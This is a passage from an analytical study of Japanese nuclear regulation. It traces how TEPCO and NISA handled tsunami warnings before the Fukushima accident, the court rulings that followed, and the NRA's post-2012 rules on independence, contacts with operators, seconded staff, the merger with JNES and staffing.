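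In July 2000 Nobuo Shuto, the professor who chaired the group, asked whether the calculated height was meant to be one that the water would never exceed, or whether plants should also prepare for something higher. The organisers replied that they wanted the former, because a nuclear plant must never release radioactivity. One of them, from the industry's research institute, later told the government committee that planning for higher waves would have made the calculated height less important and raised the question of how much to spend on something that was not going to happen. In November 2000 the organisers proposed adding no further safety margin, and the group agreed for the time being.

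NISA asked for an explanation of the method, and in January 2002 TEPCO and others told NISA staff that the result was a maximum for construction purposes and that science could not completely rule out a higher wave. In March TEPCO used the method to calculate a tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi, and raised the pump motors at unit 6. The industry federation reported the results to NISA, which gave no particular guidance. According to NAIIC, NISA used the method as its standard without examining it closely.

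The NSC was no better placed to judge the method. An official who worked on the NSC's new earthquake guidelines told the government committee that the method had simply seemed good, since it gave about twice the height of past tsunamis. The panel that drafted the guidelines had several seismologists but no specialist in tsunamis or coastal engineering, and one of its working groups discussed tsunamis at only two meetings, in early 2003. One member argued that the NSC should write its own tsunami guideline if the danger was serious, and otherwise leave the matter to the ministry. The group's leader did not decide between the two.

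The guidelines, issued in September 2006, included a brief passage requiring designers to consider a tsunami that was extremely rare but possible, without defining "extremely rare". Several of those involved had in mind a period of more than 100,000 years, as for active faults, while the industry's method relied on documents covering a few hundred years.

### From the 2002 warning to the 15.7-metre estimate

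At the end of July 2002, five months after the society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the Pacific coast. It concluded that a tsunami earthquake, which raises a much larger tsunami than its shaking would suggest, could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The industry's method assumed that no large one would occur off Fukushima, because nobody had recorded one there.

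NISA reacted quickly, asking TEPCO in August 2002 to simulate such an earthquake off Fukushima. It gave way after its officials met Makoto Takao, a TEPCO engineer, who wrote in an email that he had resisted for about forty minutes. The email emerged in court years later.

The civil engineers' group then considered the warning in a new project on tsunami probabilities. The project weighted and combined different views of where earthquakes can happen. For example, suppose experts give a weight of one half to the view that large tsunami earthquakes can occur off Fukushima. If a certain wave would come once in 1,000 years under that view, the view contributes a frequency of once in 2,000 years. The weights came from a questionnaire to members of the group and outside experts, in which seismologists' answers counted four times as much as others'.

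NAIIC objected that TEPCO used the low frequencies this procedure produced to justify doing nothing, while refusing to carry out a full tsunami risk assessment because the technique was too uncertain. NAIIC also called the procedure unfair. The extra weight given to seismologists somewhat weakens that charge, but TEPCO's position on the technique was inconsistent.

In January 2006, after a tsunami flooded seawater pumps at an Indian plant in 2004, NISA and JNES started a study group on flooding, with operators attending as observers. The group assumed that water stood one metre above ground level at each plant for an unlimited time, and found that the water would enter the buildings and disable the power supply. TEPCO stressed in May 2012 that the study was only an exercise and that nobody had considered how likely such a flood was.

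That October, by TEPCO's own account, NISA told the federation orally that the civil engineers' method was good enough and that safety was assured. In the same conversation, NISA warned that a wave slightly above the calculated height could disable the low-lying pumps and damage the reactor core. It asked operators with little margin to consider specific measures and to tell their senior managers, and at TEPCO the message reached the head of the nuclear division. TEPCO emphasises that NISA did not mention flooded buildings, but the warning did cover core damage.

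Much of what happened next inside TEPCO came out only in criminal and civil trials. Toshihiro Okuyama reconstructed the events from the testimony in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of the ten-year follow-up to the private commission's report. Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers decided that the recheck against the 2006 guidelines required using the 2002 warning. In spring 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. The engineers began considering a breakwater and a seawall.

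Their superiors were sceptical. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second-ranking manager in the department responsible, told prosecutors that he thought measures against such a height were unrealistic. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 warning and to keep the old design height until the study was finished. Takao testified that he "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to buy time. TEPCO says it made the request to the society in June 2009, almost eleven months after Muto's decision.

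The delay then made it harder to plan countermeasures. In July 2009 Sakai's group proposed a team from several departments to do this. The manager responsible for the earthquake safety of equipment questioned whether they could approach busy manufacturers without a definite water level, and Sakai conceded that they could not. The company did not set up the team.

NISA's recheck should have exposed the tsunami risk, but the interim reports that TEPCO submitted in 2008 and 2009 dealt mainly with shaking and left tsunami safety to the final report. NISA accepted TEPCO's design-basis ground motion in July 2009, before it had seen the company's tsunami assessment. The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO's internal target slipped to January 2016. NAIIC found that NISA knew about the delay and tolerated it on the grounds that the recheck was voluntary. NISA also reviewed tsunami heights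 in private and kept no records of the reviews.

TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later the tsunami flooded the ground around units 1 to 4 to levels between about 11.5 and 15.5 metres.

| Date | Event | TEPCO | NISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Industry method gives 5.4–5.7 m | Knew | Knew; gave no particular guidance |
| July–August 2002 | Earthquake headquarters warns of tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima | Knew; resisted a simulation | Knew; asked for a simulation and gave way |
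| January–July 2006 | Study group finds that a flood 1 m above ground would cut off power | Knew, as observer | Knew, as organiser |
| October 2006 | NISA warns operators about the pumps | Knew, up to the head of the nuclear division | Knew |
| Spring 2008 | Estimate of up to 15.7 m | Civil engineers knew, then senior nuclear managers | Did not know |
| 31 July 2008 | Muto postpones countermeasures | Knew | Did not know |
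| September 2009 | TEPCO tells NISA of an estimate of around 9 m, based on an earthquake in the year 869 | Knew | Knew; issued no order |
| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO reports the 15.7 m figure | Knew | Learned of it |

Events in the last weeks before the accident suggest that NISA might have acted eventually. The earthquake headquarters was about to publish a new edition of its evaluation, which included evidence of the earthquake of 869. Okuyama quotes an email of 22 February 2011 in which Takao told Muto that a NISA examiner had mentioned possible instructions to operators. On 3 March engineers from TEPCO and other power companies met officials of the education ministry, which ran the headquarters' secretariat. The TEPCO engineers asked them to change a passage that could suggest such earthquakes had happened repeatedly. A revised draft of 8 March added a sentence saying, in effect, that the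 data were insufficient to tell whether they had. That may have been a fair scientific point, but TEPCO made it in a closed meeting, and the document could have cost the company a great deal of money.

### American measures that went no further than NISA

In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the American regulator ordered its plants to prepare for explosions and fire that could destroy large areas of a plant. The measures, known as B.5.b after a section of the order, included equipment and training for cooling the reactor if normal systems and power were lost. American officials briefed NISA staff on them in 2006 and again in 2008. NISA neither passed on the information nor required similar measures.

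NAIIC accepted that the material was sensitive because it concerned terrorism, but argued that NISA could have given operators the necessary parts of it and required them to act, and that this might have prevented the accident.

Portable equipment would have been more likely to help at some reactors than at others. Crews at unit 1 would have had about three hours to connect it, in the dark, on a site covered in debris. In TEPCO's simulation, fuel damage began about 43 hours after the tsunami at unit 3 and about 76 hours after it at unit 2. At unit 3 the last cooling pump stopped at 02:42 on 13 March, and crews did not get fresh water into the reactor until 09:25. Trained staff with pumps and batteries already on site could plausibly have prevented a gap like that, if the tsunami had not destroyed the equipment too.

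NISA knew more than the operators in this case and had no operator analysis to assess, so a gap in expertise cannot explain why it did nothing. Caution about secrecy partly explains it, but NISA could have ordered portable pumps and batteries without mentioning terrorism. Such an order would also have meant binding rules for accidents beyond a plant's design, which regulators had avoided since 1991.

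### The defence that the science was unsettled

TEPCO (2012) argued in its accident report that the 2008 estimate was a trial calculation with hypothetical inputs, and that the staff involved thought such a wave would not really occur. There was not yet an agreed model of the fault off Fukushima, so the company had used one from elsewhere. Its staff also believed that the existing method had a comfortable margin, since it gave about twice the height of past tsunamis.

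The 2002 warning had scientific critics. Litigation papers published by the education ministry, MEXT (2026), describe a letter dated 8 August 2002 to the chairman of the committee responsible. Its writer questioned whether the 1611 earthquake, one of the cases behind the warning, was of the relevant type. The writer also argued that the committee should state plainly that its evaluation was far less certain than those for other regions, because a government committee carries much more weight than a research paper. In his reply of 21 August, the chairman defended the reading of the 1611 earthquake and agreed that the committee needed to think about how to express uncertainty.

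The case for the warning was also substantial. The MEXT papers also list three tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. After repeated discussions about how to divide up the sea floor, the committee treated the whole strip near the trench as one region because its structure was similar from north to south. On this view, the lack of a recorded earthquake off Fukushima was due to chance and a short record.

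Neither side could prove its case in 2008, so the defence is right that a 15.7-metre wave was not an established prediction, but this is weaker as a reason for waiting. Toshimichi Kaneto, who worked under Takao, testified that they had no technical material to overturn the warning, and that he expected the society's study to call for countermeasures anyway. NAIIC argued that an operator must manage a danger it cannot rule out, without first spending years making the evidence more certain. A seawall needs a design height, but an operator can keep portable pumps and batteries, of the kind the Americans had ordered, on high ground without knowing the height of the wave or even expecting one.

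### What the courts decided

Japanese law makes an operator compensate victims of a nuclear accident whether or not it was at fault. Evacuees who also sued the state had to show that officials had acted illegally by not using their powers. In March 2017 the Maebashi District Court became the first to rule that the state was liable. Other courts disagreed with one another, but by the end of 2021 three of the four high court judgments awaiting a final decision had gone against the state.

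The Supreme Court ruled for the state on 17 June 2022, by three votes to one. It reasoned that the same accident would probably have happened even if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 warning, because the company would probably have built a seawall designed for the estimated tsunami. The actual earthquake was much larger than the estimated one, and its tsunami also came over the site from the east, where the estimate did not call for such a wall. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, as he considered the warning a reasonable basis for an order and thought that waterproofing the buildings in addition to building a seawall could have prevented the accident.

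The majority ruled on whether an order would have worked. It did not decide whether the warning was reliable enough to act on, so its judgment does not support the view that NISA judged the science correctly.

Courts considered what TEPCO's managers could have foreseen when three former executives, including Muto, were tried for professional negligence. Prosecutors had declined to charge them, but a citizens' panel forced the trial. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025. The outcome depended on whether the executives had been obliged to shut down the reactors until protection was ready, a much more demanding duty than finishing a seismic recheck on time or fitting watertight doors.

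TEPCO's shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The judges found the 2002 warning credible enough to require action and thought waterproofing could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court, which heard much the same evidence, reversed the ruling in June 2025, holding that the warning was not strong enough for the directors to have foreseen the tsunami.

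### Whether NISA lacked knowledge or will

In the tsunami case, a lack of expertise explains well how the industry's method became the standard. Officials at NISA and the NSC did not see that the method left out tsunamis older than the written record, or ask what would happen if the water rose higher than it predicted. A few tsunami specialists could have raised both points.

A lack of expertise at NISA explains the years from 2008 to 2011 less well. TEPCO withheld its 15.7-metre estimate from NISA, so even expert staff could not have reviewed it. However, the calculation needed only a public warning and existing simulation methods, so NISA could have asked JNES for a separate estimate.

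TEPCO's experience suggests that employing specialists is not enough, and that a regulator would also need to give them good access to the people who decide. The company had people who understood tsunamis, but their managers overruled them. Okuyama reports that Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling them. Masao Yoshida, the head of the department, later described himself as almost an amateur in the field. The civil engineers ranked below the reactor engineers and rarely got to speak to Muto. Sakai even encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to their superiors in the smoking room.

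The strongest evidence that NISA lacked the will to act concerns a danger it had already recognised. In October 2006 it said that losing the seawater pumps would damage the core. In September 2009 TEPCO told it that a wave of around 9 metres was possible, and the pumps stood on ground 4 metres high. NISA needed no further technical judgement to see that such a wave could damage the core, though an official might still have doubted that it would come soon.

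It is harder to tell whether NISA lacked knowledge or will at the August 2002 meeting. Days after the warning appeared, its officials asked TEPCO for the right simulation, but they gave up after forty minutes of argument with an engineer who knew the subject better. They might have held out longer if they had had their own calculation. By 2009 TEPCO had given NISA a figure, and NISA still did not order the company to act.

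## The 2012 law and the rules on dealing with operators

The government's first plan after the accident was a bill that Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda's cabinet sent to the Diet in January 2012. It would have moved NISA's work from METI to a new agency under the Ministry of the Environment. A single official, rather than a commission, would have run the agency and answered to the environment minister, and a panel of experts would have monitored it. This would have separated regulation from promotion but kept the regulator inside an ordinary ministry headed by a politician.

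The Liberal Democratic Party and its ally Komeito, then in opposition, proposed a commission that no minister could direct. This was an unlikely proposal from the Liberal Democrats, who had governed Japan for most of the years when one ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The two parties argued that an agency head who answers to a minister will find it hard to refuse one. They also had the accident in mind. The previous prime minister, Naoto Kan, had flown to the plant the morning after the tsunami, and his office had involved itself in technical decisions there. Their argument was sound, because moving the regulator to the environment ministry would have protected it from METI but not from the cabinet, which also decides energy policy.

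The parties compromised in June 2012, largely on the opposition's terms, and the Diet passed the law on the 20th. The compromise also barred the prime minister from overruling the commission's technical judgements on plant safety in an emergency. The planned agency was never created, but the NRA Secretariat took its Japanese name, *Genshiryoku Kiseichō* ("nuclear regulation agency").

### What the law gives the commissioners

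The Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) set up the NRA under Article 3 of Japan's law on government organisation. Such a body can issue rules and make binding decisions in its own name, whereas the NSC could only advise. Article 5 of the Act states that the chairman and commissioners exercise their authority independently, and other articles make that independence harder to take away.

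The prime minister appoints the chairman and four commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet. They must have excellent knowledge and experience of nuclear safety. They serve five-year terms and can be reappointed. Two of the first four commissioners had two-year terms and the other two had three-year terms, so that the whole commission would not leave at once. The prime minister can appoint a chairman without the Diet's prior consent only in narrow circumstances, such as a nuclear emergency when the posts of chairman and deputy are both vacant. If the Diet later refuses its consent, the prime minister must dismiss that chairman immediately.

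The prime minister can dismiss a commissioner only for an illness that prevents the person from working, a breach of duty, or conduct unbecoming of the office, and not for a decision the government dislikes. The prime minister must also hear the NRA's opinion and win the consent of both houses of the Diet. "Unbecoming" is vague, but a government that interpreted it broadly would have to defend that reading to both houses.

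The Act is weaker on reappointment, because commissioners who hope for a second term know that the prime minister will decide whether to nominate them. A single, longer term would have removed this incentive to please the prime minister. The Act also does not provide for a list of candidates drawn up by outsiders, which NAIIC recommended two weeks after the Diet passed the Act.

The Secretariat works for the commission, and its head runs it on the chairman's orders. No minister stands between the staff and the commissioners, which is a large change from NISA. The commissioners may still not hear about every problem. The five of them cannot read every calculation in an application, so they rely on the staff to tell them which ones are doubtful. TEPCO's tsunami engineers also worked for the executives who decided on countermeasures, and had trouble getting the executives' attention.

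The NRA must report to the Diet every year, through the prime minister, and must disclose the information it holds to guarantee the public's "right to know". In 2013 each house set up a special committee on nuclear issues, and the NRA's chairman attends their meetings. The 2012 legislation also changed the reactor law. According to the outline of the bill, it removed the planned use of nuclear energy from that law's purposes and from the criteria for granting a licence, so the regulator no longer has to consider whether a reactor suits the national energy programme.

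After an accident, the NRA can enter a site, question people and seize documents. Anyone who lies to its investigators can be fined up to 300,000 yen, and so can the company. That is trivial for an electric utility, so the fine itself is unlikely to deter one with something to hide.

### The review due within three years

The Act's supplementary provisions required the government to review the NRA's administrative position within three years and to consider moving it to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister and above the ordinary ministries. The review also had to take into account NAIIC's report, whose findings had come too late to be used in the Act.

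A team of officials led by a deputy minister met three times between September 2014 and September 2015. It sorted the issues into seven groups and decided at its first meeting that the government had largely dealt with five of them, including independence, transparency and staff expertise. In its final report, presented on 4 September 2015, the team saw no need to move the NRA. It argued that countries place their regulators in different parts of government and protect them in other ways. The table shows the arrangements the team described in 2015.

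| Country | Where the regulator sat | Protection from political orders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside all departments | The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct |
| United Kingdom | Public corporation overseen by the work and pensions department | The government could not give orders in particular cases |
| France | Independent authority | Members took no instructions from the government |
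| Sweden | Under the environment ministry | Ministers could not intervene in particular cases |
| Finland | Under the social affairs and health ministry | No ministry could take over its decisions |
| Japan | Under the environment ministry | Commissioners decide independently; removal for misconduct needs the Diet's consent |

The comparison supports the team's conclusion about location. Sweden's regulator was also under an environment ministry and, more importantly, that ministry did not promote nuclear power. But the team judged the NRA's independence mainly by its legal form and published policies, much as the IAEA had judged NISA's in 2007. The team did not examine particular decisions to see whether the NRA had resisted pressure.

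According to the minutes, the last meeting lasted 45 minutes and the deputy head of METI's energy agency attended. METI promotes nuclear power, so its part in a review of the regulator's independence from the ministry is odd, though the minutes are not evidence that METI influenced the result.

The main practical change was to emergency planning outside the plants. Secretariat staff had done most of this work alongside their other jobs, and in October 2014 the government gave it to a new Cabinet Office unit with about 50 full-time staff. In *3年以内の見直しについて（回答）* (2015), his reply to the review team, Secretariat head Yasuhiro Shimizu had no particular view on moving the whole commission. He was more worried about a shortage of mid-career administrators and asked for a steady supply from other ministries.

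### Who can be a commissioner

Article 7 bars current employees and officers of nuclear companies from serving on the commission. The ban covers companies that run reactors, make or reprocess fuel, store or dispose of waste, or use nuclear material, and it also applies to the staff of their associations. A commissioner who takes such a job must leave office.

The bar applies only to current jobs, so an executive could resign from a utility and qualify the next day, if the prime minister nominated them and the Diet agreed. Many people in Japan who know reactor safety well have worked for or with the industry, so a long exclusion for past ties would leave few candidates. Requiring members to disclose those ties is a milder option. According to the Japanese review team, members of the French commission had to declare any relevant interests they had held in the previous five years.

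Companies can also fund commissioners without employing them, by donating to university research. Article 11 requires the NRA to adopt and publish internal rules on donations from operators, which must cover disclosure of donations for a commissioner's research and restrictions on accepting them while in office. The Act specifies neither an amount nor how far back the disclosure must go. The commissioners therefore set their own limits, and publication is the main check on whether those limits are strict enough.

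Commissioners also may not hold office in a political party, or take other paid work without the prime minister's permission. A commissioner who reveals a secret learned on duty faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen.

### Rules for meeting operators

On the day the Diet passed the Act, the upper house's environment committee adopted a resolution asking the NRA to make rules for its contacts with operators and with organisations that promote nuclear power. The NRA adopted a disclosure policy on 19 September 2012, its first day. It has revised the policy several times, and the version of January 2023 contains these rules:

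- Anyone from a regulated company who wants to meet a commissioner or an official must book in advance. The NRA publishes the booking and a record of whether the meeting took place.
- At least two officials attend a meeting about regulation. A commissioner must bring an official.
- The NRA publishes the date, the participants, a summary and the documents, normally within a week.
- Courtesy calls are exempt. But if a visit is booked for more than five minutes, or goes on for longer than that, it counts as a meeting about regulation whatever people talk about.
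- Officials may not send documents or emails as a substitute for a meeting, and must share with colleagues anything they send to a company.
- The NRA puts its orders, guidance and requests to companies in writing. If an emergency forces it to give them orally, it writes them down afterwards.

"Regulated company" here includes reactor manufacturers, subsidiaries and industry federations. The NRA withholds trade secrets, security information and inspection plans. If a meeting is part of an inspection, the NRA publishes only the important points, in the inspection report.

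These rules would have exposed some of NISA's private dealings with operators. In August 2002, NISA gave up its request for a tsunami simulation at a meeting with TEPCO. Today the NRA would probably post a summary of such a meeting on its website within a week. Publication might have made officials less willing to give way, because outside seismologists could have asked them why they did. But officials write the summaries, and one saying only that TEPCO had explained its position could leave out much of what was said.

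The published logs show how the rules work in practice. On 5 January 2026 the president of Japan Atomic Power and four colleagues made New Year calls. The NRA had scheduled five minutes for each, but according to the commissioners' log none lasted more than a minute. On 14 January a department head and four senior officials spent ten minutes warning 14 operators and research bodies about the misconduct over Hamaoka's design-basis ground motion. On 28 January officials met Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds reactors, for two hours to check its progress on a study the NRA had hired it to do. The rules let the public see that the regulator buys research from a company it regulates, but they do not reduce the regulator's need to do so.

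### The leaked Tsuruga draft

The NRA broke its own rules in its first six months. A panel of outside experts had been studying the ground under Japan Atomic Power's Tsuruga plant, and its draft report found that a fault under reactor 2 was probably active. The Japan Times (2013) reported that this finding could force the company to scrap the reactor at great cost. On 22 January 2013, about a week before the panel was due to publish the draft, Tetsuo Nayuki, a senior Secretariat official, gave the company a copy.

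The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, called this "a thoughtless act". According to UPI (2013), the NRA reprimanded Nayuki and sent him back to the education and science ministry. The Japan Times reported that the NRA had sacked him, which is a little too strong.

Carelessness only partly explained the leak. In a decision of 6 February 2013, the NRA found that Nayuki had met the company alone, for a long time, and that they had discussed regulation. In a series of earlier meetings about procedure, the company had asked how the discussion would proceed, and had urged the NRA to consult a wider range of experts and let the company present its views. Nobody had made clear whether talk about procedure counted as talk about regulation, so the rules had not been applied to these meetings. The NRA concluded that the repeated meetings had led to the leak.

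The company's requests were reasonable, and it could have made them in public. But a series of friendly private meetings about reasonable requests can make an official feel that sharing a draft is only fair.

The NRA tightened the policy five days after it reprimanded Nayuki. It extended the two-person rule to all meetings with operators, applied the publication rule to procedural talks, and introduced the five-minute limit. Managers had to register the next day's appointments centrally, and the chairman received the list. Later versions relaxed the two-person rule for genuine courtesy calls.

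The leak gave Japan Atomic Power about a week extra to prepare its response. It suggests that the NRA's early discipline was weak, though to its credit the agency made a quick and specific correction. Because the rules still depend on officials to record their own meetings, they work better against carelessness than against an official who wants to hide a contact.

### Meetings with the promoters

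For its first ten years the policy covered operators but not METI, although the upper house committee and NAIIC had both wanted openness about contacts with the promoters of nuclear power too. This gap mattered in 2022, when Secretariat officials were meeting METI's energy agency about the regulation of ageing reactors. The 2012 legislation had limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20, and the government was considering changing the limit.

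The commissioners discussed these meetings on 28 December 2022. In January 2023 the Secretariat proposed applying the same publication rules to METI's nuclear divisions and to the nuclear sections of the education and science ministry and the Cabinet Office, and the commission agreed. The change came only after the meetings had become a problem, just as the 2013 change followed the leak.

Two gaps remain. The policy does not require the NRA to publish its meetings with politicians, although NAIIC asked for this too. Commissioners must publish their private discussions of a case only when three or more take part, so two can discuss it without a record. The second gap is easier to defend, because commissioners need some room to discuss ideas informally and two of them cannot outvote the other three.

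### Staff on loan from companies

Article 7 applies to the five commissioners but not to the Secretariat, some of whose staff are seconded from private companies. These staff become civil servants for a fixed period and then return to their employers. The ban on moving staff to ministries that promote nuclear power does not prevent this, because it covers only government bodies.

CNIC examined these secondments in January 2026, using the yearly figures that the Cabinet Secretariat collects from ministries. It found that the number of secondees at the NRA had risen significantly since 2012, though it did not consider their share of its 1,064 staff particularly high. CNIC was more concerned that employees of regulated companies and their subcontractors worked in the licensing departments and regional offices as well as the research departments. Some staff in these posts held meetings with regulated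 companies and published the summaries.

The number of people on fixed-term loan from the private sector has grown across the whole government as well as at the NRA. The government-wide total rose from 4,057 in October 2019 to 5,720 in October 2025, an increase of about 41 per cent. Of the 2025 total, 3,790 came from companies. But the practice is a particular problem for a regulator when it decides on applications from the companies that lend it staff.

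Government rules bar secondees from work connected with their own company and from posts with the power to grant it licences or approvals. This stops an engineer from reviewing an application that their employer wrote. The rules work less well for a subcontractor's employee, because the subcontractor may depend on orders from several operators. They do not cover general questions, such as how strictly reviewers should read a standard, where a lenient reading for one operator would help them all. Secondees also learn how reviewers think and which arguments persuade them, and take that knowledge back to the company.

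The contact policy does not distinguish between secondees and permanent officials. Under its wording, one of the two officials required at a meeting with an operator could be on loan from another operator. The NRA could easily close this gap by requiring at least two permanent officials to attend.

Secondees are useful because they know how plants work day to day, which NISA's inspectors often did not. The Act's supplementary provisions also call on the government to recruit actively from private companies. But a permanent recruit from an operator brings the same knowledge and does not plan to return. Secondees are probably a reasonable compromise in the research departments, but in licensing the benefit has to be much larger to justify the doubt they create. The NRA would do better to hire permanently for licensing jobs, even if it takes longer. CNIC's evidence shows a conflict of interest,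 but CNIC did not identify any decision that a secondee had influenced.

### Whether the NRA keeps too much distance

The industry has made the opposite complaint, that the NRA handed down judgements without enough discussion. In a June 2013 statement, Takuya Hattori, then president of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, called for frank exchanges with operators and others. He noted that Niigata Prefecture and the city of Tsuruga had asked the NRA's chairman for an explanation and not received one. He preferred the American regulator's practice of exchanging views with operators in public and publishing each commissioner's decision with the reasons for it.

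In a second statement in February 2015, Hattori credited the NRA with staying strictly independent while it wrote new standards and reviewed reactors with limited staff. But he wanted deeper dialogue, for example in the disputes over active faults, which he thought the two sides had not argued through until both were satisfied.

Part of this criticism is fair. A regulator that knows less than an operator needs to hear the operator's best arguments, and an engineer who expects a published summary may speak more cautiously. In a proposal of November 2021, the NRA acknowledged that its rules discouraged its own researchers from discussing their work with company scientists at academic conferences, because they had to write and publish a summary each time. This requirement was meant to protect the regulator's independence, but for nine years it had made it harder for its specialists to learn.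 The NRA then exempted researchers, but not their senior managers, from the requirement at conferences open to researchers generally.

Hattori's standard for the fault disputes is much less reasonable. If discussion must continue until both sides are satisfied, an operator that could lose a reactor can prolong it indefinitely by never being satisfied. TEPCO gained years in a similar way by asking the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 tsunami warning. The Tsuruga panel's draft already allowed new evidence to change its judgement, which gives an operator a fair chance to respond but no veto.

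The contact rules do not limit how often or how long the NRA can meet an operator, so they cannot explain most of the distance that Hattori described. Contact has since become easier. In March 2026 the forum's president told a METI advisory panel that the NRA and the Atomic Energy Association (ATENA), an industry body, were making progress in their talks on how to regulate the replacement of old plants, and called this very worthwhile.

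Kanna Mitsuta of the environmental group FoE Japan (2026) objected to the same talks in *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating nuclear regulation"), complaining that the NRA met operators and ATENA repeatedly but never met critical experts or citizens' groups. She thought the NRA only pretended to be strict and in practice coached applicants until they passed. As an example, she cited a citizens' group that supports a lawsuit against old reactors. The group alleged that the NRA had not checked the original data on metal samples that Kansai Electric uses to measure the ageing of a reactor vessel at its Takahama plant.

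Mitsuta and Hattori both want the NRA to listen more, but to different people. Operators are bound to get more of its time, because they submit the applications. The contact rules make those meetings visible but don't give anyone else a hearing. Independent specialists could question an operator's analysis in ways the NRA's staff might not think of, and regular technical meetings with them would take few of the NRA's resources.

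## Staffing the new regulator

To hire permanent specialists instead of borrowing engineers from companies, the NRA needs posts for them, money to pay them and people willing to apply. The Diet tried to provide for this in the 2012 Act. Article 6(1) of its supplementary provisions required the government to act promptly on five matters concerning Secretariat staff:

- pay and conditions that reflect expertise, responsibility and qualifications
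- enough posts for new recruits, with active hiring from universities, research institutes and companies in Japan and abroad
- study abroad, postings to international bodies and foreign regulators, and exchanges with universities
- a training centre
- secure funding for all this, in an account of its own

The article contains no numbers or deadlines. It places the duty on the government because the NRA can't set its own pay scales or create posts, and has to request money and posts every year.

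The NRA's funding is separate from the operators but still subject to politics. In fiscal 2025 (Japan's fiscal year begins in April) its budget was 65.6 billion yen after a mid-year addition, and about three quarters of it came from the government's special account for energy, according to the appendix to the NRA's annual report. For fiscal 2026 the NRA asked for 72.6 billion yen and received 55.1 billion. It has requested 89.3 billion for fiscal 2027, including the cost of moving its headquarters. Cabinets that want reactors running can therefore limit what the regulator spends, though a gap between request and grant is normal for any Japanese ministry and is not in itself evidence of pressure.

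The Act suggested appointing foreign experts to posts where they could comment on Japanese regulation as outsiders, but this has had little effect on recruitment from abroad. Although the NRA has a group of international advisers, the international measures in its 2026 personnel strategy involve training Japanese staff and sending them overseas. Applications and review meetings are in Japanese, which probably rules out most foreign engineers for everyday review work.

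### The first staff

The government planned about 485 posts for the new regulator, and METI officials filled most of them as NISA's nuclear staff moved across. Few outsiders joined at first. Charts in the Secretariat's personnel strategy paper of September 2026 show no new graduate hires for fiscal 2013 and 33 for fiscal 2014. The NRA hired 22 technical staff with experience elsewhere in fiscal 2013.

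During the NRA's first year, when it was writing the new safety standards, most of its staff had regulated the same plants before the accident. The government had no obvious alternative, since hardly anyone else in Japan knew how to run a licence review. The five commissioners, who came from outside METI, could change these officials' instructions much faster than the NRA could replace the officials.

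### The merger with JNES

The largest group of specialists that the NRA could bring in worked at JNES. Article 6(4) required the government to abolish JNES as soon as possible and arrange equivalent jobs for its staff in the NRA Secretariat.

NRA chairman Shunichi Tanaka told the lower house environment committee on 8 November 2013 that merging JNES into the NRA would let the regulator use JNES's skills directly, according to the committee's draft minutes. He said JNES had collected research, advised the regulator and inspected plants. He cited its tests of protective coatings for cables, which had contributed to the new fire standards. The merger also simplified inspections, because the law had assigned some of them to JNES and now assigned them all to the NRA.

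JNES staff were not civil servants, so the government could not simply transfer them. The bill to dissolve JNES set out a procedure:

1. The NRA's chairman advertised the jobs to JNES staff through JNES.
2. JNES asked its staff who wanted to move, and sent the chairman their names and work records.
3. The chairman selected recruits from these records, and they started on the day JNES closed.

The chairman had to keep JNES's staff together as far as possible, because their work had depended on combining what they knew. Civil-service rules normally allowed only former officials to be rehired after 60, but the bill also made JNES staff over 60 eligible.

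A lower house resolution had asked the government to maintain the salaries of JNES staff. The bill gave some of them a special allowance, based partly on their former salary, for a period to be set by the National Personnel Authority, which oversees civil-service pay. Years at JNES counted towards a civil-service retirement payment unless JNES had already made a retirement payment. The bill did not fix anyone's grade. A senior Secretariat official told the committee that the NRA would do its utmost to match JNES conditions but also had to be fair to its existing staff. Yasuko Komiyama, the member asking the questions, said that people who had joined JNES had probably never expected to become civil servants.

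Nuclear Engineering International reported that nearly 400 people moved to the NRA in a merger on 1 March 2014, bringing its staff to about 1,000. That implies the NRA had about 600 staff before the merger. This was more than the government had first planned, probably because the agency had by then taken over safeguards and other work from elsewhere in government.

The merger with JNES gave the NRA expertise that would have taken many years to recruit. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the NRA hired about 30 experienced people a year, and at that rate it would have needed about 13 years to hire 400. But many JNES staff were over 60, and few were young. The veterans had worked through the years when Japan was building most of its reactors, so their experience was valuable but they would soon retire.

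### Numbers and ages

The NRA Secretariat had 1,064 staff in January 2026, 49 per cent of them aged 50 or older, according to a presentation by NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka at a Science Council of Japan symposium that month. The total had risen slightly, to 1,091, in the strategy paper of September 2026.

The NRA had 1,121 authorised posts in April 2023. If that number has changed little, roughly 5 per cent were empty when Yamanaka spoke and 3 per cent by September, which is not alarming. The government added five posts in fiscal 2026 to strengthen the organisation, and the NRA has asked for 60 more in fiscal 2027. Of these, 24 are for work such as inspecting the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and decommissioning Fukushima Daiichi, 14 are for new technologies including fusion, and 22 are for computer systems, security, recruitment and other support. The cabinet usually decides on such requests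 in late December.

Turnover is a bigger problem. The table combines Yamanaka's figures for experienced hires with the Secretariat's for graduates and leavers.

| Fiscal year | New graduates | Experienced hires | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 21 | 32 |
| 2021 | 29 | 16 | 69 |
| 2022 | 26 | 23 | 50 |
| 2023 | 40 | 49 | 40 |
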